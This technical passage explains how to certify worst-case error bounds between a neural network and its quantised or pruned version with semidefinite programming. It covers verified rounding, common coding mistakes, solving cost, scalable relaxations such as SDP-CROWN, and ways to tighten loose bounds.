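*VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2012) documents a MATLAB toolbox that calls an ordinary SDP solver and then computes verified bounds that account for all rounding errors. Jansson and colleagues tried an early version on 85 problems from a standard test library. It produced the kind of verified bound a compression certificate needs for all 85, and the median extra time was 4.5% of the solving time. A verified bound from the other side, which would show how much room for improvement the optimum leaves, took a median of 2.4 times the solving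 time and didn't exist for the 32 ill-posed problems. Only the first bound matters for safety. Warnings from the solver SDPT3 were a poor guide to difficulty, since it gave none for 27 of the 32 ill-posed problems.

*Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (2016) applies VSDP to the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The verified bounds can be very tight but never perfectly sharp. For large problems, VSDP may return a bound that is valid but far too large, or even infinite and therefore useless.

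One can also avoid rounding errors altogether by replacing the solver's output with nearby fractions and checking the matrix condition exactly. According to Roux and colleagues, this is the most common method for sums of squares. It can fail for degenerate problems because some SDPs have only solutions with irrational entries, as Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024) point out in *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs*. This difficulty doesn't arise if M can be strictly negative definite, because the condition then still holds after small changes to the multipliers, and there are always fractions close enough.

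The highest level of assurance requires a proof of the checking program itself. *Numerical Computations and Proofs* (Roux, 2025) describes ValidSDP, a library that Roux and Érik Martin-Dorel wrote for Coq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step of a mathematical argument. The library proves polynomial inequalities from a solver's approximate output and includes a machine-checked proof of the Cholesky test. To use it for compression bounds, someone would have to state the quadratic constraints and the theorem in Coq, which looks feasible because their proofs are short.

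### When the solver finds no solution

A solver may report that the SDP is infeasible, meaning that no multipliers satisfy the matrix condition. The requested bound then cannot be proved from these constraints, but the compression error may still be small.

Suppose an engineer fixes γ at 0.01 to test whether the error stays below 0.1. For the single neuron without coupling constraints, the SDP is infeasible because the smallest provable γ is 0.64, even though the true error is 0.05. With the coupling constraint added, the same test succeeds by a comfortable margin.

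If γ is free, the SDP for a feed-forward network with a bounded input set should never be infeasible, as long as it includes the input box constraint and a sector constraint for every neuron. The sector constraint φ(s)(s − φ(s)) ≥ 0 contributes a negative multiple of φ(s)², so we can choose a multiplier for the last layer that outweighs the error term. This adds positive terms in the outputs of the previous layer, which a larger multiplier there can outweigh, and so on back to the input. The box constraint can then outweigh the input terms, and a large enough γ offsets the constant, though the resulting bound may be enormous. If the solver reports infeasibility, the cause is probably a missing constraint, a coding error or numerical trouble.

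However, the SDP can be correctly infeasible when the user has fixed some of the γ terms. With γ = 0, for instance, the bound must be zero when both inputs are zero. If a rounded bias makes the networks' outputs differ there, the bound is false and no multipliers can prove it.

Jansson and colleagues also note that solvers sometimes report infeasibility when a solution exists. VSDP can try to verify the report. A proof of infeasibility is a matrix that satisfies all the relaxed constraints and violates the requested bound. For the single neuron without coupling, the values a = 0.8x, b = 0 at x = 1 and x = −1 together give such a matrix. The matrix shows which impossible behaviour the constraints have failed to exclude.

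### Mistakes that produce false bounds

Rigorous arithmetic proves that M has no positive eigenvalue, but it cannot tell whether M is the right matrix. Some coding errors make the bound too small:

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign on the output difference in the error matrix | The bound is zero for any two networks |
| Multiplier of a ≥ 0 not restricted to non-negative values | The constraint becomes a = 0, so the neuron never fires |
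| Full coefficient of φ(s)s in both mirrored positions of the complementarity matrix | The bound applies to neurons that output 2·ReLU(s) |
| Output biases left out | A constant offset between the networks disappears |
| Constraints for always-on neurons kept after enlarging the box | The bound ignores inputs that turn those neurons off |

The first mistake appears in the paper by Li and colleagues. Their error matrix has a minus sign in front of the whole matrix, which reverses the sign of the output difference as well as that of the γ terms. All its terms are then zero or negative, so the matrix condition can hold with every γ arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the networks. Their published bounds are far above zero, so their code presumably has the correct sign. The matrix condition in their theorem also lacks the factor V, which converts hidden values into outputs. This mistake is less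 dangerous because the matrices usually no longer have matching sizes, so the software will report an error when adding them.

Other false bounds come from constraints that do not hold for the network, such as a sector constraint for truncation when the hardware rounds to the nearest step, or the invalid pairwise constraint from LipSDP. Solving the SDP does not reveal the error, and a false constraint often makes the bound look tight.

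Running both networks on sampled inputs is a good way to catch such mistakes. The bound is false if any input in the input set produces an output error that exceeds it by more than the test's rounding error. With the sign error above, the two-neuron example would get a bound of zero, but evaluating both networks at x = 1 would show a difference of 0.05.

It is even better to test the constraints one by one, by putting the true values of all neurons for each sampled input into η and evaluating every constraint matrix without its multiplier. Each inequality should come out non-negative and each equality zero, up to rounding. This shows which constraint is wrong, and it can find a false one even when the final bound is above the sampled errors. Comparing the reference network with itself tests the coupling constraints. With the same input to both copies, the bound should be zero up to solver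 tolerance, and a larger value suggests that a constraint is missing or links the wrong neurons.

None of these tests can prove that a bound holds. Suppose a coding error gave a bound of zero after the removal of the ten-input neuron described in the first section. Random inputs would almost certainly miss the corner where that neuron fires, so they would not reveal the error, nor would they expose constraints that fail only in that corner. The proof depends on the short arguments behind each constraint and on the verified eigenvalue.

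## How tight the bounds are and what they cost to compute

A bound that passes every check in the previous section can still be too large to use or take too long to compute. Li and colleagues measured tightness and solving time on small random networks. The bounds became looser with each added layer, and solving time rose so steeply that the same SDP could take months for a small network from a real application.

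### Experiments on quantised random networks

Li and colleagues generated 100 random ReLU networks for each depth from one to four hidden layers. Every network had one input, one output and ten neurons per layer. They rounded the weights, biases and input with a step size of 0.25, solved the SDP for inputs between −1 and 1, and compared the bound with the actual error at 100 evenly spaced inputs. The error never exceeded the bound at any of these inputs.

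They report tightness as a log gap T. The printed formula subtracts the logarithm of the bound from that of the squared error, which gives a negative number whenever the bound holds. All the reported values are positive, so the calculation must have used the opposite sign:

T = ln(bound²) − ln(error²)

The bound here is the certified limit on the error at a particular input. T is computed from the squares of the bound and the error, so the bound is e^(T/2) times the actual error. That is about 4 times the error when T is 2.72 and about 20 times when T is 6.01.

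| Hidden layers | Neurons per network | Mean T | Bound ÷ error at mean T | Smallest T | Bound ÷ error at smallest T | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.72 | 3.9 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.86 s |
| 2 | 20 | 3.90 | 7.0 | 1.85 | 2.5 | 3.4 s |
| 3 | 30 | 4.60 | 10 | 2.69 | 3.8 | 19.8 s |
| 4 | 40 | 6.01 | 20 | 3.90 | 7.0 | 87.8 s |

The mean T makes the bounds look worse than they are for someone who needs a single worst-case number, because it includes inputs where the two networks agree almost perfectly and T becomes very large. Suppose the bound is 1 everywhere and the error is 0.5 at one input and 0.005 at another. The mean T is then 5.99, which corresponds to a bound 20 times too large, although the bound is only twice the largest error.

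The smallest T, which Li and colleagues apparently average over the 100 networks, is more informative. It occurs at the input where the bound comes closest to the error, and the largest bound divided by the largest error can't be smaller than the ratio at that input. If the bound is nearly flat, the largest bound divided by the largest error can't be much larger than that ratio either. With four layers, the average coefficients are γ = 10,893, γ₁ = 1,066 and γ₂ = 61, so the squared bound rises only from 10,893 at x = 0 to about 12,020 at x = ±1. The worst-case bound is therefore a little over 7 times the largest error they observed. The same reasoning gives a ratio between 1.5 and 1.8 for one layer, between 2.5 and 3.3 for two, and between 3.8 and 4.5 for three. These figures are rough because they combine averages over different networks.

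The average coefficients for four layers give an absolute error bound of about 110. The paper doesn't report how large the networks' outputs were, so it is hard to tell whether an error of that size would matter.

Li and colleagues also varied the step size, using 100 random networks with two hidden layers and 20 neurons. (They print the step sizes as 2 to 32, but presumably mean 1/2 to 1/32.) The error and the bound shrank at similar rates as the steps became finer. By contrast, the interval bounds of Debbas and colleagues barely changed with finer steps over large boxes. A bound that shrinks with the step size can help an engineer choose the number of bits.

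The SDP bounds on a single network's output are much tighter than Li and colleagues' bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs. Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with the exact maximum for random networks with ten inputs. The average bound was 1.12 against a true 1.07 for one hidden layer (about 5% too high), and 2.52 against 2.04 for two (about 24% too high). The comparison with Li and colleagues is rough because the networks differ, but a difference is probably harder to bound in relative terms, since it is usually much smaller than the two outputs and the same slack makes up a larger share of it.

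### Unrelated networks and a pruned network

Li and colleagues also bounded the difference between unrelated random networks of the same four sizes, with separate inputs x₁ and x₂. The mean T was 3.37 for one layer, 5.08 for two, 6.01 for three and 7.18 for four, so the typical bound rose from about 5 to 36 times the error. Solving took 1.2 to 78.6 seconds, about as long as for the quantised networks.

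The bounds are looser for unrelated networks, probably because their neurons have no counterparts with almost the same weights. The coefficient γₓ, which accounts for the distance between the inputs, averaged 16,532 for unrelated networks with four layers, compared with 0.009 for quantised networks of the same depth.

Li and colleagues say that T was at most 2 over most of the input space when the networks had one input and one output. That may describe the two-layer example they plot, but it doesn't fit their averages, since even the smallest T for two-layer networks averages 2.35.

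The paper tests pruning on one random network with 20 neurons, setting the weights of the eight hidden neurons with the smallest 2-norms to zero. It plots the error and the bound as surfaces but reports no average T or solving time. The test shows that the method runs on a pruned network, but one example is weak evidence of how tight the bound usually is.

### What the experiments did not test

None of the networks was trained or performed a real task. Training changes how strongly a network amplifies small errors, so the bounds could be tighter or looser for trained networks than for random weights. Li and colleagues note that the bounds loosen when the input and output have several dimensions, but their tables include only networks with one input and one output.

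An engineer can calculate the worst-case error of a ReLU network with one input exactly, without an SDP. The network's output consists of straight segments, so the engineer can find the points where the slope changes, add the points where the rounded input jumps, and calculate the error from these. One-input networks are good for testing a bound because the exact error is known. The SDP becomes useful with dozens of inputs, where the number of segments becomes very large, but Li and colleagues report no figures for that case.

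### Why the solving time grows so fast

Li and colleagues report that computing the bound takes time of order n⁶ and memory of order n⁴, where n is the number of neurons. These powers come from the number of multipliers, which grows as n² because almost all of them belong to pairs of neurons. Two networks with 40 neurons each, for example, have three constraints for each of the 80 neurons and three cross products for each of the 1,600 pairs with one neuron from each network, which makes about 5,000 multipliers.

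At every step, an interior-point solver such as MOSEK solves a system of linear equations with one unknown for each multiplier. The number of unknowns grows as n². Storing the system takes memory proportional to the square of that number, or n⁴, and solving it takes time proportional to the cube, or n⁶.

The growth in measured solving time approaches this rate as n increases. The time quadrupled from 10 to 20 neurons, which corresponds to n^2, then grew as about n^4.3 from 20 to 30 neurons and about n^5.2 from 30 to 40. It grows more slowly for small problems because fixed overheads make up much of the time.

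The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons, 7.5 times as many as the largest networks in these experiments. If solving time grows as the sixth power of the number of neurons, it would rise from 87.8 seconds to 15.6 million seconds, or roughly half a year. With a power of 5.2, it would still be about five weeks. The memory needed for the equations would rise from about 0.2 gigabytes for 40 neurons to almost 600 gigabytes for 300. This is a rough extrapolation from one computer and one solver, but it shows that the original SDP is impractical even for networks that are tiny by current standards.

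Most of this computation comes from coupling every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other. If each neuron had cross products only with its counterpart, a pair of 300-neuron networks would need about 2,700 multipliers, fewer than Li and colleagues used for 40 neurons. The matrix would still be larger, with about 600 rows instead of 83, but the solving time should fall from months to a manageable length. Li and colleagues don't report how much looser the bound would become.

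Experience with DeepSDP suggests that removing some couplings between neurons may loosen the bounds only slightly. Fazlyab and colleagues found that most couplings between pairs of neurons were redundant. Removing those within a layer didn't loosen their bounds at all, whereas couplings between layers were very effective at tightening them. They could not tell in advance which pairs would help.

### First-order methods

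Researchers have solved much larger SDPs to certify the robustness of a single network. The usual task is to prove that no change to a given image within a small radius can change the label the network assigns. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. The remaining methods in this section all address this problem, not the difference between two networks.

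A brief literature search found no SDP bounds published in 2025 or 2026 on the difference between two networks. The latest related result it found was Drummond and colleagues' 2022 comparison of a predictive controller with a neural network. Any judgement about whether the faster methods would work for compression therefore rests on reasoning rather than published tests.

First-order methods avoid the large system of equations by taking more steps, each of which needs much less computation. They can directly minimise γ + δR, the corrected γ from the previous section, by adjusting the multipliers slightly at each step. To estimate the largest eigenvalue of M, which determines δ, they repeatedly multiply M by a vector. Since M is built from weight matrices and multipliers, each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, and the computer never has to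 store M.

Dathathri and co-workers introduced a memory-efficient solver for robustness certification in 2020, and Li and colleagues considered it promising for applying their own bounds to larger networks. The solver raised the limit on network size, but Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, still consider SDP relaxations impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with this solver and hardware acceleration. They estimate the computational complexity of existing SDP verifiers at roughly n³, which is consistent with SDPs that have only a few constraints per neuron.

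The idea should also work well for a pair of networks. Each multiplication by M would need passes through both networks, and coupling each neuron with its counterpart would add only a few operations per neuron. Coupling all pairs of neurons would remove the advantage, because two networks of 5,000 neurons each would have 75 million multipliers for cross products alone.

### Splitting the matrix by layers

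A second approach exploits the order of the layers. The ReLU constraints on a single neuron multiply its output only by itself and by values from the previous layer. The full matrix includes products between, say, layers 1 and 4, but no constraint uses them.

Chordal decomposition leaves these products out. It replaces the full matrix with a chain of smaller ones, each covering two neighbouring layers, and requires them to agree where they overlap. If none of the small matrices has a negative eigenvalue, the missing products can always be filled in so that the full matrix has none either. The bound is therefore the same. With nine layers of 200 neurons, the full matrix has 1,801 rows for the hidden neurons and the constant, while a matrix for two neighbouring layers has 401.

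*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) compared several SDPs for certifying robustness on a 64-core machine. Two of the three networks classify MNIST digits and have nine layers of 100 or 200 neurons. The third sorts small photographs into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table gives the average time per image and how many of the correctly classified images were certified.

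| Network | Full matrix | Split by layers | Split by layers, with extra constraints | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 100 | 6,717 s | 559 s, 41 of 96 | 3,699 s, 41 of 96 | 5,896 s, 25 of 96 |
| 9 × 200 | 48,817 s | 906 s, 56 of 100 | 12,184 s, 56 of 100 | 5,054 s, 71 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | solver failed | 72,136 s (one image) | 92,776 s (one image) | 2,091 s, 121 of 139 |

Splitting the matrix made certification 12 times faster for the smaller MNIST network and 54 times faster for the larger one. Some of this speedup may come from removing neurons that are always off, which the split version also does.

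The decomposition works for a pair of networks if we treat layer k of the reference network and layer k of the compressed one as a single joint layer. A coupling constraint between corresponding neurons contains their two outputs and the values that enter them. These values depend only on the previous joint layer, so the matrix for those two joint layers contains all the products in the constraint. The error bound also fits the decomposition because it multiplies inputs only with inputs and last-layer neurons only with last-layer neurons. Each small matrix has about twice as many rows as it would for a single network.

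Coupling constraints between different layers break this pattern. A constraint that links a neuron in layer 1 of the reference network with one in layer 4 of the compressed network needs products that none of the small matrices contains. With many such constraints, the SDP can barely be decomposed. Li and colleagues allow coupling between any two layers, so their SDP can't be split without dropping some constraints. The dropped constraints may be useful, since couplings between layers tightened the DeepSDP bounds, but all the constraints between counterparts would remain.

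The timings of Boyer and colleagues allow a rough guess at how long a pair of networks would take. Certifying one image on the 9 × 200 network with the split matrix took 906 seconds for nine SDPs, one for each wrong digit, or about 100 seconds per SDP. Doubling the size of each matrix would multiply this by 8 if the time grows with the third power of the size and by 64 if it grows with the sixth, so an error bound would take between a quarter of an hour and two hours. This is probably an underestimate for a large input box, where few neurons would stay off for every permitted input and drop out of the SDP. Many do in the tests of Boyer and colleagues, which change each pixel by at most 0.015.

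### One SDP for many outputs

Boyer and colleagues' new method also certifies the robustness of a single network, but it handles all wrong classes in one SDP. Earlier methods solve a separate SDP for each wrong class to check whether its score can overtake that of the correct class, so a network with 100 classes needs 99 SDPs per image. The new SDP has an additional unknown for each wrong class. In the exact problem, the unknown for the most dangerous class equals 1 and the others equal 0. The SDP relaxes this condition.

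It also replaces each ReLU neuron that is always on with a weighted sum of earlier neurons. This more than halved the solving time for the SDPs that handle one class at a time with extra constraints.

On CIFAR-100, the new method took 35 minutes per image, while the older methods took 20 to 26 hours on the one image tried. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the new method certified 121 of those. On the smallest network, however, it was ten times slower than the simple split version and certified fewer images.

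An engineer compressing a network could use the same kind of selector to bound the largest error among all outputs with one SDP, instead of solving one SDP per output.

Removing neurons that are always on is riskier for a pair of networks. The weighted sum that replaces such a neuron can depend on neurons several layers back, which creates products that the split matrices can't contain. Boyer and colleagues replace these products with linear upper and lower bounds, which loosens the result somewhat. In a compression proof, those looser bounds could be wider than the small differences that the coupling constraints are meant to track.

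### Numerical trouble in deep networks

Numerical instability is an obstacle as well as speed. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) showed that SDPs for verifying the robustness of one network become unstable as the network gets deeper. Solvers work best when a problem is strictly feasible, which means that some permitted matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda and colleagues measured how far above zero a permitted matrix's smallest eigenvalue can be.

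The networks had 20 neurons per layer and took images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. For MNIST, the margin fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. A solver using 512-bit numbers completed at least 94% of the problems for networks with up to eight layers. With ten layers it completed 18% for MNIST and 26% for a similar collection of clothing images, and with sixteen it completed none. The networks had at most 320 neurons, so their size did not cause these failures.

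Ueda and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the ReLU equality constraints and the upper limits on each neuron's output. They tried five ways of changing the problem and solved 88% of the cases where existing methods had failed.

The SDP also becomes harder to solve as the two networks become more similar, because its matrix of products is forced to have an eigenvalue near zero. For the neurons ReLU(0.8x) and ReLU(0.75x) with x between −1 and 1, the coupling constraint keeps the squared difference of the outputs below 0.0025. Any permitted matrix that includes both outputs must then have an eigenvalue of at most 0.00125, and finer quantisation pushes this eigenvalue even closer to zero. The extreme case is an unchanged neuron entered twice, for which the multipliers in the previous section grew without limit. It should help to replace the compressed neuron's output with its difference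 from the reference neuron's output, divided by the largest value that difference can take.

### SDP-CROWN

The largest networks that have benefited from SDP relaxations were bounded without an SDP solver. Chiu and colleagues start from bound propagation, a fast method that bounds each activation function by straight lines and passes these bounds through the network layer by layer. Because it treats every neuron separately, it works well when the input set is a box but badly when the set is a ball, where a large change in one input leaves less room for changes in the others.

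For example, to bound −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) from below on the disc of radius 1, bound propagation encloses the disc in a square and obtains −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1. The constant is −1 because (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2 reaches 1 at the corners of the square. On the disc, this expression never exceeds 0.707, so a constant of −0.707 is enough. In n dimensions, the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n.

*SDP-CROWN* uses an SDP relaxation to derive a general formula for this constant. The formula adds only one parameter per layer, whereas a full SDP adds about n² for a layer of n neurons. Chiu and colleagues certified the robustness of an image classifier with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters in 73 seconds per image. They reached a verified accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 2.5% for ordinary bound propagation. Attacks on the network put an upper limit of 72.5% on this figure for any method.

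*SDP-CROWN* is faster than a full SDP, but its bounds are looser. On the smallest network, the only one on which Chiu and colleagues could run a full SDP, the full SDP reached 53% and *SDP-CROWN* reached 32.5%. They also retrained all their networks to respond weakly to changes in the input. On networks without such training, *SDP-CROWN*'s bounds can become much looser.

*SDP-CROWN* encloses the values that enter a layer in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and this matters for compression. For our two neurons, the values entering the ReLUs are s = 0.8x and t = 0.75x, which lie on a short diagonal line where s and t never differ by more than 0.05. The enclosing ellipse also contains the point s = 0.8, t = −0.75, where they differ by 1.55. The method would therefore discard almost all the information that the proof needs about the pair, which is that s and t rise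 and fall together.

A successor, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps this information for the first layer by using the tilted shape that the weights produce from the previous layer's set, instead of enclosing that shape in an upright ellipsoid. This would normally require constraining a large symmetric matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The paper instead rescales the matrix and requires each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which takes less computation to check. This test guarantees the original condition but also rejects some matrices that satisfy it.

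On five image classifiers trained without special regularisation, the successor raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods. It too certifies one network at a time. An engineer could apply it to compression by combining the reference and compressed networks side by side into one network that outputs their difference. The tilted shape would preserve the close link between s and t in the first layer. In later layers, it would also include approximation errors from earlier layers, which could easily exceed the small differences caused by quantisation.

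## What to do when the bound is too large

Suppose an engineer can tolerate an output error of 0.10, but the SDP certifies a bound of 0.28. The compressed network may be off by 0.28 at some input, in which case it needs more bits or less pruning. Or its worst error may be 0.04, and the proof is too weak to show it. The remedies differ, so the engineer should find out which problem it is before changing anything.

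### Telling a loose proof from a large error

The true worst-case error lies between the largest error anyone has found and the certified bound. If a search finds an error of 0.04, a better proof could reduce the bound of 0.28 by a factor of seven at most. If the search finds an error of 0.12, no proof can bring the bound down to 0.10, so reaching 0.10 requires changing the network.

The usual search is gradient ascent on the output difference. It starts at a random input, computes the gradient of ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖² by backpropagation through both networks, and takes a small step in that direction. If a coordinate leaves the box, the search moves it back to the edge. It repeats this a few hundred times from many starting points, including some corners of the box.

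Compression complicates this search in two ways. First, a rounded input has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A common remedy is to set x₂ = x₁ when computing the gradient but use the real rounding when measuring the error. Second, the error can jump at a grid point, so the search should then test values just above and just below the nearest grid points. In the earlier example with a rounded input and truncation, the error is 0.05 at x₁ = 1 but almost 0.2375 just below it.

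The search also has difficulty with a pruned neuron that rarely fires, such as max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9), because the output difference gives the search no direction. Ascending on the neuron's input value, rather than the output difference, leads straight to the corner where the neuron fires, because that value's derivative with respect to each xᵢ is 1. It is worth running one such search for each pruned neuron.

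A large gap between the bound and the observed error can still mean that the search missed the worst-case input. This is less of a concern for Li and colleagues' one-input networks, because 100 evenly spaced points cover a single input fairly well. Most of the factor of seven between bound and error in their four-layer networks therefore probably comes from looseness in the proof.

To find where the bound becomes loose, the engineer can treat each hidden layer in turn as the output and divide its bound by the largest difference found there between the original and compressed networks. The layer where this ratio jumps needs better constraints.

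### Adding only the constraints that help

Coupling every pair of neurons makes the SDP very slow, and Fazlyab and colleagues found most such constraints redundant. The solver's output can help to choose which ones to add. Besides the multipliers, an interior-point solver returns a matrix Z, which describes the worst behaviour that the current constraints allow. Its entries stand for products of the entries of η. An omitted constraint can tighten the bound only if Z violates it.

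Without the coupling constraint, Z for the neuron ReLU(0.8x) and its compressed version ReLU(0.75x) represents the impossible behaviour a = 0.8x, b = 0, averaged over x = 1 and x = −1. The error e = a − b is then 0.8x, so the left side of the coupling constraint e(0.05x − e) ≥ 0 is −0.6. Z therefore violates the constraint, and adding the constraint lowers the bound from 0.8 to 0.05.

This suggests starting with a small set of constraints. For two 40-neuron networks, three constraints per neuron and four cross products per pair of counterparts make 400 multipliers, compared with about 5,000 for the full set. After solving, the engineer evaluates all the omitted constraints on Z, which takes little time, adds the most violated ones and solves again. If Z violates none of them, the bound is the same as the full set would give, with much less computation.

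For a single pair of ReLU neurons, the complete set of ReLU constraints from Vahedi Noori and colleagues adds no purely quadratic constraint beyond those implied by the four cross products and the two complementarity equations. Write a′ = a − s and b′ = b − t, so that a, a′, b and b′ are all non-negative and aa′ = bb′ = 0. Any purely quadratic constraint on the pair has non-negative coefficients p², p′², r² and r′² on the squares of a, a′, b and b′, because each of these numbers can be positive while the others are zero. Subtracting the square (pa + p′a′ − rb − r′b′)² from the constraint then leaves only cross products with non-negative coefficients and multiples of aa′ and bb′. The newer set can therefore help only with groups of three or more neurons, or when linear terms are involved.

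Li and colleagues use only three of the four cross products. Adding the fourth, (a − s)(b − t) ≥ 0, can tighten the bound. For example, let f₁(x) = ReLU(x) − x and f₂(x) = ReLU(−x) + x for x between −1 and 1. Their difference is −x, so the worst-case error is 1. The other constraints allow both neurons to output zero at x = 1 and at x = −1, which makes the difference −2x and the bound 2. The fourth cross product rules this out because its left side would be −x² = −1, and the bound falls to 1. These two functions are not a network and its compressed version, and nobody seems to have measured the gain for real compressed networks, but the constraint adds only one multiplier per pair of neurons.

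### Computing the range of each neuron first

A simple interval calculation can show that many neurons never switch. If input i has centre cᵢ and half-width rᵢ, the value s = w·x + b that enters a neuron lies between

w·c + b − Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ and w·c + b + Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ

Applying the activation function to both ends gives the range of the neuron's output, which is then an input range for the next layer.

A ReLU neuron is always on if the lower end is positive and always off if the upper end is negative. Knowing this makes the proof tighter as well as smaller. Let

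f₁(x) = ReLU(0.8x + 1) − ReLU(0.8x + 2)

and let compression change both weights from 0.8 to 0.75. For x between −1 and 1, the values entering the first pair of neurons are at least 0.2 and those entering the second pair at least 1.2, so all four neurons are always on. Both networks output −1 everywhere and the error is zero. The coupling constraints alone say only that each neuron's error lies between 0 and 0.05x. They allow one neuron to be off by 0.05 and the other by nothing, and so they give a bound of 0.05.

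Drummond and colleagues note that slope limits can also be tightened. If the inputs to a pair of tanh neurons stay between 1 and 2, the slope lies between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. An input difference of 0.05 then causes an output difference of at most 0.021.

Interval ranges widen quickly with depth because the calculation treats the inputs of each neuron as independent. Solving two smaller SDPs for each neuron, one for the lowest value of s and one for the highest, gives tighter ranges. This is worthwhile mainly for neurons whose interval range extends only slightly past zero. All ranges have to hold for both networks over the whole input set, including rounded inputs that fall just outside the box.

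### Splitting the input box

The engineer can also divide a box into smaller ones that together cover it, and certify each separately. The largest of the resulting bounds holds for the whole box. Within a smaller box, fewer neurons switch between on and off, and the range limits are tighter.

Splitting the input range at zero lowers the bound for the earlier pair, ReLU(0.8x) and ReLU(0.75x), from 0.8 to 0.05, even without coupling constraints. Below zero, both neurons are always off, so the error is zero. Above zero, both are always on, so the error is 0.05x.

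Halving the largest box in every direction made the interval bounds on the ACAS Xu networks 6.3 times narrower on average, which gives an idea of how much splitting helps in deeper networks. However, Debbas and colleagues did not certify all the pieces of a larger box, and an SDP may benefit less because its bounds are tighter to begin with.

Halving the range of every input to a five-input network produces 32 boxes. If each SDP took 88 seconds, as with the four-layer networks of Li and colleagues, all 32 would take 47 minutes on one computer, and they can run in parallel. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so splitting all inputs works only for networks with few inputs. With more inputs, the engineer can repeatedly split the box with the largest bound, because that box determines the overall bound. Each split is made along the one input that reduces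 the bound most.

### Changing the compressed network

If the search has found a real error above the tolerance, the next step is to find out which parts of the compression cause it. One way is to compress one layer at a time, leaving the others uncompressed, and bound the error from each.

An extra bit reduces the error more for some weights than for others. In the two-layer chain from the section on constraints, rounding changes the first weight from 0.8 to 0.75 and the second from 0.6 to 0.5. For positive x, the reference output is 0.48x and the compressed output is 0.375x, so the worst error is 0.105, of which 0.03 comes from the first weight and 0.075 from the second. Giving the second weight one more bit halves its step size to 0.125. Rounding to the nearest step then gives 0.625, the compressed output becomes 0.469x, and the worst error falls to about 0.011. An extra bit on the first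 weight changes nothing, because 0.75 is still the nearest step to 0.8. With rounding toward zero, an extra bit would not help the second weight either, because 0.6 would still become 0.5.

Pruning by magnitude can also remove neurons that have a large effect on the next layer. A removed neuron's direct effect on that layer is at most its largest output on the input set times the size of its outgoing weight. The range calculation gives the largest output, so the engineer can rank the removed neurons by this product and restore the highest first.

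Sometimes changing a bias is enough. In the pruning example, the removed neuron contributed 0.1·ReLU(−0.5x), which lies between 0 and 0.05. If we add 0.025 to the output bias of the pruned network, the error lies between −0.025 and 0.025, which halves the worst case. The same method works whenever the error always has the same sign, as it often does when rounding toward zero, provided the bias format is fine enough to store the correction.

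### Letting the SDP choose the weights

So far the engineer has chosen the compressed network and the SDP has judged it. Drummond and colleagues turn the method round. The user fixes the number of layers and neurons in a small network, and the SDP chooses its weights and biases so as to minimise the worst-case error. They call the result a reduced-order network, after the control-theory practice of replacing a large model with a smaller one. The solution comes with its own error bound, in the form

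‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ≤ γₓ‖x‖² + γ for every x in the box

where f is the reference network and g the small one.

The difficulty is that unknown weights multiply unknown multipliers. Let the small network have one neuron, z = ReLU(ψx), whose weight ψ is unknown. Its complementarity constraint, with multiplier λ, adds the term

λz(ψx − z) = λψ·zx − λz²

to the sum in the proof. The coefficient λψ is a product of two unknowns, so the matrix condition is no longer linear. It has become a bilinear matrix inequality, which is not convex, and a solver can get stuck at a poor solution.

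A change of variables replaces the product λψ with a single unknown, F, so ψ no longer appears in the SDP. Once the solver has found F and λ, the weight is ψ = F/λ, which requires λ to be positive. For example, λ = 2 and F = 1.5 give a weight of 0.75.

However, ψ also appears in other constraints. The cross product with a reference neuron, a(z − ψx) ≥ 0, has its own multiplier τ and adds the product τψ, which differs from λψ. Drummond and colleagues therefore require τ = jλ, where the user fixes j in advance, so that τψ = jλψ = jF. They treat the constraint z − ψx ≥ 0 in the same way, with a multiplier kλ. In a larger network, j and k become matrices, which the paper calls J₁ and J₂.

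The unknown output weights cause one more problem, because the squared error contains their squares. A standard device called the Schur complement removes these squares without any loss. When m and l are single numbers, the condition m + l² ≤ 0 holds exactly when the matrix with rows (m, l) and (l, −1) has no positive eigenvalue. This matrix is linear in l, but the method adds one row for each output.

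After these steps, the problem is an ordinary SDP. But fixing j and k excludes many combinations of weights and multipliers, so the solution is usually not the best small network, and its bound is looser than necessary.

A small case shows how much depends on j. Let the reference network be a = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and let the small network also have one neuron. A perfect copy exists, with ψ = 1. Take j = 1, k = 0, an output weight of 1 and all multipliers equal to 1. The squared error and the constraints then cancel:

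(a − z)² + a(z − x) + z(a − x) − a(a − x) − z(z − x) = 0

The SDP can therefore find the copy and certify an error of zero. With j = 0 and k = 0, no remaining constraint forces the small neuron to fire, so the relaxation allows z = 0 at every input for any ψ. The certified bound then can't be better than the bound for a network with a constant output.

The choice of k also affects the bound. If k = 1, the proof must include the term λ(z − ψx). At x = −1, where the small neuron is off, this term equals λψ, and γₓ + γ must be large enough to offset it. An engineer who can do several runs should try different values of j and k.

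Drummond and colleagues describe J₁ and J₂ inconsistently. The text on their second example says both were zero in the examples, but an appendix pairs each neuron in the small network with one neuron in the reference network (j = 1) and sets every k to 1. The appendix is probably right, because the reported bound fell as the small network grew, which could not happen if J₁ and J₂ were zero.

### Two examples and the limits of synthesis

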